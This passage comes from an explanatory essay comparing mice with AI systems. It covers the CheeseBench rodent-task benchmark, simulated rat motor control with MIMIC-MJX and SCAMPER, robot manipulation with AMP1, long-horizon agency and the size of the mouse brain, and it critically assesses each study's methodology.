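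Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack the physical common sense that children have. They also report that a model often lined itself up almost correctly with a ball and then just missed it, which sounds more like a problem with steering. Their own instructions probably contributed to it. The prompt told the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. Suppose that a ball is 15 units away and 12 degrees to the right. A model that goes straight ahead will miss its centre by

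15 × tan 12° ≈ 3.2 units

which is about three times the agent's width. If it makes the smallest turn the prompt allowed, it will miss by the same amount on the other side. The model could get round this by turning right and then part of the way back, but that takes extra commands. The children controlled their animal continuously from a keyboard.

The children had other advantages. They could learn from one task to the next, while the models started each task afresh because a longer record would have cost too much. A model that turned 180 degrees saw only the final view, so it could turn past a ball without seeing it. The study is good evidence that these models couldn't do the tasks with these controls, but much weaker evidence about what they understood, for the reasons Firestone gave about competence and performance.

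All three models are also more than two years old, and nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the same tasks. Researchers still use the tests. A survey of benchmarks for robots, *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), includes O-PIAAGETS, a set of object-permanence tests built in the arena. The nearest recent result comes from a different simulation. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks that require searching a scene, rearranging objects or adapting when something changes. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, fully achieved 13 of the 60 goals. So current models still have trouble acting in a simulated physical world, but these tasks differ too much from those given to the children for the scores to show how much models have improved since 2024.

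### Nine rodent experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) recreates nine standard rodent experiments as grids drawn in ASCII text characters. Rows of # signs represent walls, and an arrow shows the model's position and direction. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. It receives rewards and penalties as numbers, and it has to discover the goal of each task for itself because all nine tasks use the same general instructions.

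At each turn, the model sees its last five exchanges with the program, sends up to eight moves, and can write itself a note of up to 500 characters. The table lists the tasks and Bugaud's estimated success rates for trained mice or rats.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a platform hidden under the surface | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one hole that leads to shelter | 80% |
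| Star maze | Find the corridor that leads to the goal | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the arm that holds the reward | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | After a pause, choose the option it has not just seen | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other side before a shock | 70% |
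| Conditioned place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where it received a reward | 75% |

The estimates average 78.9%. Bugaud tested six open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and seven proprietary ones. He also ran a program that moved at random and a Q-learning program like the one in the labyrinth example, except that it could also plan a path to any goal it had already found.

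Bugaud drew every task as a map from above, as a smaller map centred on the player, and as a rough first-person view made of shaded characters. For each model and task, he counted only the view with the best result. Using only the map from above would lower the scores by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, and the last column applies that range to each model.

| Player | Overall score | Approximate score with the map from above |
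|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 72–82% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% | 67–77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 67–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | 66–76% |
| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9% | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% | 61–71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 55–65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (best open-weight model) | 68.0% | 53–63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | 41–51% |
| Random moves | 38.0% | Not given |
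| Q-learning program | 31.2% | Not given |

Four models beat the rodent estimate in the middle column. In the last column, only Opus 4.7 might still do so.

### The radial arm maze

The largest improvement came in the radial arm maze. Eight corridors lead out from a central hub, and four of them have food at the end. The player can't tell from the food alone whether an arm has been emptied or never had any, so it does best to keep track of where it has been. Psychologists use the maze to measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind during a task. A rodent succeeds if it collects all four rewards without re-entering an arm it has emptied.

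Suppose that a mouse knows which four arms hold food but forgets every visit. It needs four different arms in four choices, and its chance of getting them by luck is

4/4 × 3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4 ≈ 9.4%

The best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest model in the same family, succeeded in none. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 90% and Opus 4.7 reached 100%. Opus 4.7 had only ten trials, and a model with a true success rate of about 72% could plausibly succeed in all of them, but luck can't explain the jump from 10%.

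A trial can last 400 moves, but the model sees at most its last 40, so it has to record earlier visits in its notes. The test therefore partly measures how well a model keeps notes, which is not part of the test for rats. The open-weight models could keep the same notes but still failed, so Bugaud concludes that the weakness was not inherent in the transformer design or his interface. He suspects that the leading models improved through better training after pretraining, probably including reinforcement learning with tools.

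The maze may also have been easier for the models than for the rodents. One of the simplifications Bugaud lists is that models weren't penalized for going back. If a model passed whenever it had collected all the food, it could keep searching the same arms until it did. And if the map showed the food and removed it once eaten, the model wouldn't need to remember where it had been. Even in a strict version, a rat or a model can avoid repeating arms while remembering very little, by always taking the next arm clockwise. Experimenters can prevent this by briefly shutting the player in the hub or by opening only some of the arms at first.

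### The shuttle box

The shuttle box has two compartments. A warning, usually a sound, comes on, and a few seconds later the floor under the animal gives it a shock. The animal can avoid the shock by crossing to the other compartment during the warning. In CheeseBench, the warning is text and the shock is a negative reward.

The leading models did badly here. Most succeeded in 10% to 40% of trials, and only Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models overall, reached 60%. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded in 95%. Bugaud suggests that the leading models acted more cautiously while it was still unclear what the rewards meant. If so, they did the opposite of the language model in the robot arena, which ran straight in.

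The number of trials may explain some of the difference. Bugaud gave the proprietary models 10 trials per view and planned 40 for the open-weight models on this task. Suppose a model keeps its notes between trials and gets six shocks before it understands the warning, but none afterwards. It would score 40% over 10 trials and 85% over 40. The 70% figure for rats was measured after five sessions of 30 trials each, which gave them 150 trials to learn from.

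The Q-learning program's score of 100% is stranger, because it must include the first trial, when the program's table was empty and it could not yet have learned what the warning meant. Unless some practice went uncounted, a player can pass this task just by moving around enough to be on the right side in time. Some weaker models may then have scored high because they moved often, and the leading models may have scored low because they tended to stay still. GPT-4.1 stayed still most of the time across the benchmark. Bugaud could separate learning from frequent movement by counting how often each player crosses when there is no warning. Until someone does this, the shuttle box results are poor evidence that the leading models are worse than rats at learning to avoid danger.

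### How much the overall scores can bear

The proprietary models' scores are based on only 10 trials in each of nine tasks. Opus 4.7's overall score of 86.7% means 78 successes out of 90, seven more than the rodent estimate, which corresponds to 71. About half or more of the model's 12 failures probably occurred in the shuttle box.

Counting only the best of three views changes the score by more than that lead. With 10 trials per view, a model that succeeds 70% of the time on every view would average about 8.2 successes on its best one, because one view usually does better by luck. It would score about 82% and appear to beat the rodents, although its true rate is well below theirs. With 40 trials per view, luck matters less and the same method adds only about 6 points, so it also exaggerates the lead of the proprietary models over the open-weight ones.

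The rodent figures are even less certain. Bugaud estimated them from published learning curves without testing any rodents on his tasks. He decided what would count as a success on his grid, then estimated how often a trained animal would achieve it. The original measure for the water maze was the length of the animal's path, not a success rate. For the shuttle box, he used rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while inactive rats avoided only about 53% of the shocks. He lists 90% for lever pressing beside a training period of five sessions, but the mice took 6.5 sessions on average to reach the required standard.

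The package page of *CheeseBench* gives the same nine percentages as the paper but credits five of them to different studies. It also gives 3 training sessions for the delayed non-match task, while the paper gives 30. Bugaud calls the estimates order-of-magnitude reference points. A difference of eight percentage points can't mean much against such a rough baseline.

In some tasks, the grid removes the difficulty. In a real Morris water maze, the platform is hidden under cloudy water, and the animal has to learn its location from landmarks around the pool. On Bugaud's map, a symbol marks the platform. He tested a program that finds the shortest path to any visible goal without learning, and it succeeded every time. The star maze also has a visible marker. The model still has to work out that the symbol is worth reaching, but one trained on thousands of text games will probably infer what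 a G on a map means.

Bugaud also varied the settings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its score ranged from 20% to 57%. He reports that the model did worse when it was given a longer record of its past moves and when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The second finding is doubtful. Four of these experiments included a run with the standard settings, and those supposedly identical runs scored 31.1%, 41.5%, 45.9% and 46.7%. The step-by-step run's score of 31.9% is within that range. On another set of text mazes, *SpatialBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely without step-by-step reasoning and reached 78% with it.

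CheeseBench has one author, Bugaud, who ran each combination of model and task only once. The frontier results also seem to be a late addition, because he still writes in the list of limitations that he evaluated only open-weight models. These problems don't make the main finding wrong, because the gap between the best and worst language models is too wide for them to explain, and the jump in the radial arm maze is even wider. An independent group could easily repeat the tests, since the code is public and Bugaud maintains a leaderboard for new models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would be the obvious models to test, since they did so much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3.

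### What the models may have read

Contamination occurs when a test or its answers get into a model's training data, so that a good score may reflect memory. The organisers of the 2019 competition prevented this by keeping their tasks secret, but those tasks have been public for years. Mecattaf and colleagues argue that question-and-answer tests of physical knowledge are especially vulnerable, because a model can pass by recalling an answer. In the arena, the model has to steer rather than recall a sentence. The arena also shows the model only a picture, so the wording of a question can't reveal what is being tested.

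The tests in CheeseBench are much more likely to appear in a model's training data. Psychologists have described the radial arm maze since 1976, and the articles that Bugaud used for his rodent estimates are free to read online. In his instructions, he first tells the model that it is "an embodied agent placed in a behavioral experiment". He also gives it advice that rats don't get, which is to keep track of its position, repeat whatever earns a reward and test hypotheses. When the model is then shown eight corridors around a hub, it may well recognise the maze and have learned from its training text not to enter the same arm twice.

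Rats, like models, start with a useful prior. Rodents tend to alternate between places they could visit, as the mice in the labyrinth did with left and right turns, and this habit suits a maze where the food isn't replaced. Such priors are acceptable when testing whether a machine can do the task at all, but not when testing how quickly it learns. A model that succeeds within ten trials may have recognised the radial arm maze rather than discovered its rule, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

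Researchers could change the rules to test whether a model is relying on the textbook version of a task. In the delayed non-match task, they could reward the model for choosing the option it has just seen. A model that relied on the textbook version would start with the wrong choice and have to correct itself, while one that learned from the rewards would do about as well as before. Researchers could also replace symbols such as G, which suggests a goal, with arbitrary characters.

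Contamination may not be the whole explanation, because most of the leading models failed the shuttle box, which is also a textbook experiment. They either didn't recognise two compartments on a grid, or did but still didn't act in time.

Some developers now deliberately train programs on such tests. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million examples about hidden and solid objects for training video generators, along with a 300-question test. They used human judgements to rank 14 video generators, and one they had trained on the examples did best in its category. This is a sensible way to build a better video generator, but its success is evidence only that object permanence can be taught, whereas psychologists value the ability in infants partly because nobody taught it to them.

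### Grid, arena and maze

The two benchmarks differ most in what the player has to work out for itself.

| | Text grid | Animal-AI arena | Real maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the player is | An arrow on the map shows it | It has to judge this from pictures | It has to judge this from sight, touch, smell and its own movement |
| Movement | Exact steps and turns | A rolling ball with momentum | Four legs |
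| Objects | Symbols | Solid things that block, slide and fall | The same, with weight, texture and smell |
| Failure | A lower number | A lower number | Hunger, thirst or pain |

The first row probably matters most. In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the labyrinth into a text game that described only the squares next to the player. OpenAI's o1-mini, now an old model, collected no rewards. When the team added the player's coordinates and heading, the model collected a few rewards within 600 steps. A map from above gives the player that information from the start and also shows corridors it has never entered.

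A text grid also adds a difficulty that no animal faces, because language models read characters in a line and must work out which ones are above or below each other. In *SpatialBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes when the input listed which squares were connected, but only 34% when it was a grid of characters. The weaker models on CheeseBench may have failed partly because they couldn't read the grid.

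The arena keeps some of the physical problems an animal faces. One object can hide another, a block has to be in the right place to knock down a ball, and an agent that moves too fast overshoots. But the agent is round and can only roll and turn, so it never has to grip anything or keep its balance, and nothing in the arena has a smell or texture. Neither benchmark includes hunger, fatigue or fear, so the worst consequence of failure is a lower score.

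Psychologists wanted to study memory or learning in an animal that can't read, so they reduced each of these experiments to a simple rule a rat could grasp, such as going to the arm with the food. A system that proves theorems should find the rule easy once someone has translated the maze into symbols. The text version leaves out what the rat does before it can apply the rule, such as finding its way back to the hub in a room it has never seen. CheeseBench is therefore good evidence that the best language models can now handle the logic of most of these tasks, including keeping track of past choices. This counts against the capability claim when it is based on memory or simple rule learning, but has no bearing on the claim that mice are better at perceiving and moving.

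The laboratory behind the Mouse vs. AI contest could make a stricter comparison, because it already has mice running on a ball through a virtual landscape. The same equipment could show the mice a virtual radial arm maze, and a program could receive the same view at the same resolution. This would provide a rodent baseline measured on the same task the machine performs, which neither Animal-AI nor CheeseBench has.

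## Controlling a body

The player in the Animal-AI arena is a ball and can't fall over, whereas a rat has to coordinate four legs, a spine and a tail just to stay upright. The capability claim is usually strongest on skills of this kind. Neuroscientists have built a simulated rat and trained networks to move it, while engineers have trained robots to fold laundry and clear tables. The simulated rat can now gallop much as a real one does, though it decides very little for itself. Robots have become good at handling objects on a table, but even the best are slow, and many programs still fail in surroundings that differ from those they were trained in.

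### A rat in a physics simulator

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, used measurements of laboratory rats to build a simulated rodent in MuJoCo, a program that calculates how bodies move under gravity, friction and contact. A neural network controls 38 movements of the body. The network receives joint angles, balance signals, touch signals from the paws, and a 64-by-64-pixel image from a camera on the head.

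The team trained one network on four tasks. The rat had to run down a corridor and jump over gaps, collect blue balls in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and touch a ball twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart, give or take 0.1 seconds. The network received no task label, so it had to identify the task from the picture. It learned by reward and had no recordings of real rats to copy. On the bowl task, which was the hardest to learn, a network that had already mastered it also provided guidance.

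The virtual rat learned all four tasks, but it didn't move quite like a rat. A reward for getting out of a bowl is the same whether the animal climbs or flails its way out. The simulated cheetah that Shuvaev and colleagues trained slid along on its back for the same reason.

### Copying real rats

To get realistic movement, *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to imitate real rats. Six cameras recorded 607 hours of rats moving freely. Electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex of three rats and, in three others, the striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. Software located 23 points on the rat's body in every frame and fitted a skeleton to them. The networks trained on 847 five-second clips, about 70 minutes in total.

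A trained network repeats these steps 50 times a second:

1. It receives the current state of the virtual body and the poses that the real rat took over the next fraction of a second.
2. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses these coming poses into 60 numbers and adds random noise.
3. Another part, the decoder, combines the 60 numbers with the state of the body and sets a torque, or turning force, at each of 38 joints.
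4. The simulator moves the body. During training, the network earns more reward the more closely the result matches the real rat.

This is called inverse dynamics because the network works backwards from a desired movement to the forces that produce it. Lifting a paw takes different torques when the rat is walking than when it is rearing, so the network has to learn how the whole body behaves. It could then copy movements that were not in its training clips.

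Next, the team used the network's activity to predict the activity of neurons in the rat it was copying. In both brain regions, the network's activity was a better predictor than any measurable feature of the rat's movement they tested, such as joint angles, speeds and forces. It also did better than networks trained for related tasks, such as forecasting how the body will respond to given torques. The better a network imitated the rats, the more closely the differences in its activity between behaviours matched those in the brain.

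Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues later reported in *Author Correction* (2025) that a bug had excluded many neurons. The corrected analysis covers 2,654 neurons in the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 in the motor cortex, up from 843. The conclusions didn't change.

The resemblance depends partly on the body. When the team retrained the networks on bodies with half to twice the normal mass, the networks often imitated worse and predicted the neurons less well. In step 2, the network had learned to allow more noise where it did little harm. The pattern of noise differed between behaviours, and the variability of the rats' neurons followed a similar pattern. When the team spread the noise evenly or reversed its pattern, the virtual rat failed more often.

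These results count against the distance claim, at least for movement. They suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning, applied to a realistic body, arrives at something like the rat's method. They are also more informative than the correlation of 0.15 in the vision contest, because here the network had to outperform rival explanations of the same recordings. But Aldarondo and colleagues acknowledge that some combination of movement features should predict the neurons just as well, since the network computes its activity from such features. The network also did not have to choose an action, because it received the real rat's choice to rear or groom as input.

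Zhang and colleagues, who made an open version of this system called MIMIC-MJX, tested how long the virtual rat could keep imitating a real one. They trained their network on five-second clips, then had it follow three-hour recordings. Whenever the virtual rat strayed too far from the recording, the program put it back in place. About 83% of attempts lasted at least two minutes. If failures continued at that rate, half of the attempts would end within about seven and a half minutes. The virtual rat could stray from the recording without falling over, but it still relied on resets that a real rat doesn't get.

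### SCAMPER separates habit from choice

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* presents SCAMPER, a system that combines imitation with tasks. Its designers began with a network that imitates about an hour of recordings, in which rats only walk, rear, groom or sit still. They then trained a second network to do the same while passing each intended movement through a code of 16 numbers. This second network's decoder turns any such code into torques that produce a ratlike movement.

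Without a recording to follow, the virtual rat needs another way to choose codes. SCAMPER has two networks that suggest a code based only on the body's state. The motion prior mostly continues the current movement, so a walking rat keeps walking. The behaviour prior covers more of what a real rat might do next, including stopping to rear.

The difference comes from how the team trained the two priors. They trained the motion prior together with the encoder, which adapted to make its codes easier to predict and so lost some information about where the rat was going. For the behaviour prior, they froze the encoder first, so the prior could match the encoder's codes much more closely. The remaining mismatch was 5.88 nats (a unit of information), compared with 14.35 for the motion prior.

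To do a task, a further network chooses between the two at every step:

code = m + δ, when pursuing a goal

code = b + noise, when exploring

Here m is the motion prior's suggestion, b is the behaviour prior's, and δ is a correction that steers the rat toward its goal. The network learns from reward how to steer and when to explore.

The team compared SCAMPER with MIMIC-MJX and with a network that learned only from reward. The table shows the average difference from real rats over 18 gait measures, in standard deviations of the real rats' values.

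| | Walk | Trot | Gallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAMPER | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| MIMIC-MJX | 1.28 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Reward only | 3.44 | 11.01 | 5.91 |

The recordings contained no trotting or galloping, so SCAMPER progressed from walking to galloping without recorded examples. MIMIC-MJX couldn't go faster than half a metre a second. In another task, the rat had to rear to the greatest height in the recordings and hold its head there for a second. SCAMPER learned to do this reliably, MIMIC-MJX rarely managed it, and the network trained only on reward never reached that height.

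In the foraging task, the rat starts at the centre of a round arena, and treats lie beyond a certain distance. All the systems found treats that were close. When the treats were far away, only the full version of SCAMPER solved the task, and a version without the behaviour prior failed.

The mathematics of the scent shows why. Each treat's smell fades with distance along a bell curve, and the rat receives the slope of the smell at its current position. If the curve has width w, the slope at distance d is proportional to

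(d/w²) × exp(−d²/2w²)

At four widths from the treat, the slope is about 450 times weaker than at one width. A rat that starts that far away has almost no slope to follow, so it has to wander until it gets closer. An untrained network produces random torques, which mostly make the body twitch, whereas random codes from the behaviour prior make the body walk somewhere. An hour of recorded animal behaviour thus supplies the kind of prior that Karpathy's web-browsing agent lacked.

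### What the virtual rat doesn't have to sense

SCAMPER receives the slope of a smell directly, whereas a real rat has to find it by sniffing in different places and comparing the results, often in moving air. Mice can do this too, at least in the laboratory. In *An olfactory virtual reality system for mice*, Radvansky and Dombeck (2018) trained mice to find their way through a virtual landscape by smell, and place cells in the hippocampus became active as they would in a real landscape.

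SCAMPER's designers describe their rat as effectively "blind and deaf". The rat also has no muscles, because its network sets torques directly. Muscles would make control much harder. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes a model of a mouse's forelimb with 50 muscles, more than the number of torques that move SCAMPER's entire body.

The virtual rat also needs much more practice than a real one. At 100 control steps a second, its three stages of pretraining take about 1.9 years of simulated time, and learning to forage takes another seven and a half months. A real pup first leaves the nest at two and a half weeks. A computer can run all of the virtual rat's training in about 62 hours.

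The animal is also a rat rather than a mouse. *Mice and rats achieve similar levels of performance* compares the two species on a decision-making task, where the difference in their bodies matters little. It could matter a lot for movement. A mouse weighs roughly a tenth as much as a rat, and Aldarondo and colleagues got worse imitation when they only halved or doubled the mass. So SCAMPER might not work in a mouse's body without new recordings. It is also far from passing the embodied Turing test, which would require it to gnaw, build nests and do everything else a rat does.

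### Robot arms and hours of demonstration

Physical robots must handle real friction and real cameras. Most programs that control their hands learn from demonstrations, which are usually recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

Such programs need many hours of demonstrations. *RoboCasa365* (2026) provides more than 600 hours recorded by people and 1,600 hours generated by computer, for 365 simulated household tasks. Xiaomi trained a robot model on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, according to the title of a paper that *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites. That is more than eleven years of continuous recording, or five or six mouse lifetimes. A mouse learns to use its paws without anyone steering them.

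In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) got better results without any demonstrations. They connected Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model, to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. Their software, AMP1, gives the model images and lets it write code and command the arm, but includes no ready-made routines for grasping or placing. The model moves the arm, checks the result and chooses its next action.

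The team tried 12 tasks nine times each, and gave the same tasks to two programs that had learned from demonstrations, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. These are some of the results, with AMP1's average time over its successful trials:

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 182 s |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in a bin | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 403 s |
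| Put a bowl on a plate | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 484 s |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 601 s |
| Cover the cubes with cups, then uncover the yellow one | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 226 s |
| All 12 tasks | 30 of 108 | 49 of 108 | 104 of 108 | 280 s |

The comparison favours AMP1 somewhat. Its model could restart the arm after a collision, while the other programs' trials ended if a collision stopped the arm. The team also chose the tasks and used π0.5, although its maker had already announced a successor. But these advantages can hardly explain the whole difference between 104 successes and 49.

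This is probably the strongest evidence yet against the route claim. Zador, Fellous and colleagues objected that pretraining gives a network no feedback on its own actions. AMP1's model gets that feedback during the task, which seems to be enough for tabletop work. AMP1 also performed better with a better general model, without anyone first building an artificial mouse. On RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, it succeeded in 35.2% of trials with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.8% with Opus 5.5.

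When the team replaced the images with written descriptions, the model's success rate fell from 82.8% to 36.8%. Without depth readings or camera positions, the model still succeeded in 75.8% of trials by working out distances from several views, though it needed more attempts at looking and moving.

The software around the model also makes a big difference. Bagherieh and colleagues note that Opus 5.5 scored only 25.3% on 30 of the RoboLab tasks when used with a different system. Even the best AI system in the WorldLeague tests fell short on most of the simulated robot tasks. Success with AMP1 therefore doesn't mean that a current model can control any robot connected to it.

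### Too slow to be a mouse

AMP1's robot spends an average of 211 of the 280 seconds in each trial waiting for the model to reason. This does no harm when the task is to put a bowl on a plate, because the bowl stays still. The same delays would cause failure in the arena where a robot hunted mice. In simulation, AMP1 consulted its model about 35 times per trial. If the real trials were similar, each pause lasted about six seconds. At 24 centimetres a second, the robot predator would cover almost a metre and a half in that time, more than half the width of the arena.

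π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action are much faster. On the cube and the banana, which all three programs managed every time, they took 26 and 30 seconds, compared with AMP1's 182. So engineers currently have to choose between a quick program that often fails and a slow one that usually succeeds. Mice don't have to make this choice, since they can act quickly and still recover from a mistake.

Bagherieh and colleagues expect to reduce the waiting by reusing code, planning the next movement during the current one, and training small, fast models on AMP1's experience. These are all ordinary engineering, so although the mouse's speed is a real advantage in 2026, it is a poor reason to think the gap is permanent.

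### Unfamiliar homes

Films of robots doing housework can make the robots look more reliable than they are. If a robot succeeds at a task only 5% of the time, a team that films 20 attempts has a 64% chance of recording at least one success. Even honest teams usually select what they show. Bagherieh and colleagues describe their own pictures and video as curated highlights. These show the arm winning a game of chess and sorting brackets with a balance scale, but neither is among the 12 tasks with measured results.

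The robotics company Physical Intelligence designed π0.5 to work in homes it had never seen, and calls it "far from perfect". TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) reports success rates of roughly 50% to 80%, depending on the task. According to rayansmalik, in *Startups to Join*, the company's latest model at the time reached about 80% in unseen homes, although only 2.4% of its training data came from mobile robots working in homes. Both reports are secondhand, so their figures are only a rough guide.

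Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the company's newer, more ambitious model follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has not seen before. It also folded a T-shirt using a robot that had never trained on folding laundry, and did as well as expert operators on their first attempt at steering that robot. But its performance can depend heavily on how people phrase a task. In a press report carried by BusinessGhana, one of the researchers describes an air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. The rate rose to 95% after the team spent half an hour improving the explanation, so a film of one success would not show how reliable the robot was.

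Tests that give many programs the same tasks are more informative. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares 12 programs for humanoid robots that must move around and handle objects. The program that did best in new scenes, DM0.5, succeeded in 77.9% of trials on tasks it had trained on, 16.6% on new tasks and 15.5% in new scenes. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 scored 68.2%, 11.5% and 6.4%. These results come from a testbed rather than real homes, but they fit the complaint that robots fail when conditions differ from training.

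Comparisons in real homes are still rare for practical reasons. *X2Real* (2026) explains that someone usually has to set up the scene before each trial, watch for danger and judge the result. Laboratories also use different robots and rules, so they can't easily check each other's figures.

### Where mice and robots have no common score

A mouse enters strange rooms, climbs, squeezes through gaps and carries nest material in its mouth. No study appears to have scored a mouse and a robot on the same physical task of this kind. These are the nearest matches, with measurements that would make them comparable:

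| Machine result | Nearest mouse behaviour | What to measure for both |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 succeeds in 104 of 108 trials at a table | Turning and shelling seeds | Objects handled per minute, and how many it drops |
| DM0.5 succeeds in 15.5% of trials in new scenes | Finding food in a strange room | Share of new rooms in which it finds the food |
| SCAMPER finds distant treats from a given scent slope | Following a smell in the dark | Time to reach the same source in moving air |

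Robots probably come closest to matching animals in walking over rough ground. Engineers can train a legged robot by reward in simulation, without demonstrations, much as Merel and colleagues trained the virtual rodent to escape from its bowl. Four-legged robots already walk over grass, gravel and stairs. But what counts as rough depends on the size of the body. A dog-sized robot can step onto a ten-centimetre stone that a mouse would have to climb. A fair test would scale the obstacles to each body, then compare how often the animal and the robot fall and how much they slow down.

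Size also affects what hands can do. AMP1's gripper can pick up a banana, which a mouse can't lift, but it would crush or lose a sunflower seed. A robot could therefore be better than a mouse at every task people want done and still be unable to shell a seed. A small part of the capability claim would then remain true, but it would tell us little about general intelligence.

### Pursuing goals for days

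A robot that moved as well as a mouse would still need goals to pursue. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* argues that pursuing goals is a harder problem than movement. It defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and opens with the example of a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. It claims that no robot comes close to matching this behavior.

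The argument relies on a comparison with vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and others that combine information over a wider area. Researchers hoped to build machine vision by solving such steps separately and joining the solutions. They spent decades on programs that failed when the light changed or something covered part of an object. The Transmitter's essay predicts that the same will happen with agency. Neuroscientists have mapped circuits for fighting and mating, and engineers can build modules for perception, planning and action, but nobody knows how an animal balances many competing goals, as a mouse must when it is hungry, thirsty and afraid of the cat at once.

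However, the history of vision also supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers taught machines to see mostly by training large networks on many examples, and the essay itself says it is debatable how much understanding this brought. Machines might gain agency the same way, before anyone can explain how it works in a mouse.

Software agents are evidence that a system can pursue a goal over an extended period without its designers copying an animal's circuits. The essay expressed doubt that anyone could trust an agent based on a language model to submit a grant proposal through a government website. As of late 2026, such agents can work for hours on a large program, dividing up the job, writing and testing code, correcting their mistakes and keeping notes on what remains.

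A software agent works in an easier environment, though. Its files stay where they are while it reasons, a failed test shows that something went wrong, and it can usually restore an earlier version. A mouse that misjudges a jump can't undo it. The agent also gets its main goal from a person, and its work ends when it reaches that goal. A mouse has to decide for itself whether to eat, sleep or hide, and its hunger keeps growing in the meantime.

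Giving an agent several goals isn't difficult, but it is hard to build one that can meet them for days without help in a changing world. A robot vacuum cleaner already stops cleaning and returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and SCAMPER learns when to explore and when to head for a treat. Engineers could give an agent more needs than this, but most customers want a machine that does what they ask, so the lack of hungry, frightened robots is weak evidence that nobody can build them.

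In a long series of tasks, recovering from errors matters more than avoiding them. AMP1's robot succeeded in 96.3% of its trials. If it had to do 20 such tasks in a row and any failure ended the run, it would finish only 47% of the time (0.963²⁰ ≈ 0.47). Mice also make mistakes often, such as dropping food or taking wrong turns in mazes, but they usually recover and carry on.

Robots are beginning to learn from their failures. Bagherieh and colleagues gave the model AMP1 a memory for notes on what had worked, then tested it on 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Practising each task raised its success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%. When it attempted the tasks in sequence, only once each, it still reached 57.6%, and its notes from earlier tasks helped with later ones. The model's connection strengths never changed. Notes may be a workaround, as Zador, Fellous and colleagues would say, but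 they carry experience between tasks, which a machine needs to work for days.

Robots still act alone for much shorter periods than a mouse in a pantry, which may go its whole life without help. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that enables "complex tasks longer than ten minutes". RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that worked autonomously 92% of the time at a dry cleaner's, according to the company. Over an eight-hour shift, the remaining 8% comes to about 38 minutes. That could be one long breakdown or 76 half-minute rescues, about one every six minutes. The average time between rescues would be a better measure of agency than the percentage.

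## Computing power and attempts to copy the mouse brain

AMP1's robot spends about three-quarters of its time waiting for a model to finish reasoning, so perhaps robots lag behind mice because computers are still too weak. If so, the capability claim will stop being true as chips improve, even without other advances. We can test this by estimating how much computing a mouse brain does, though the estimate depends heavily on what we count.

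### The mouse brain in numbers

An adult mouse brain takes up less than half a cubic centimetre and contains 63 to 70 million neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). About 52 million of these are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and only about 8.6 million are in the neocortex. The total varies between strains, but nobody takes a strain with nearly 40% more neurons to be 40% more intelligent. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* gives 50.5 million neurons for a common laboratory strain, C57BL/6, while earlier work with the same method found about 70 million in Swiss mice.

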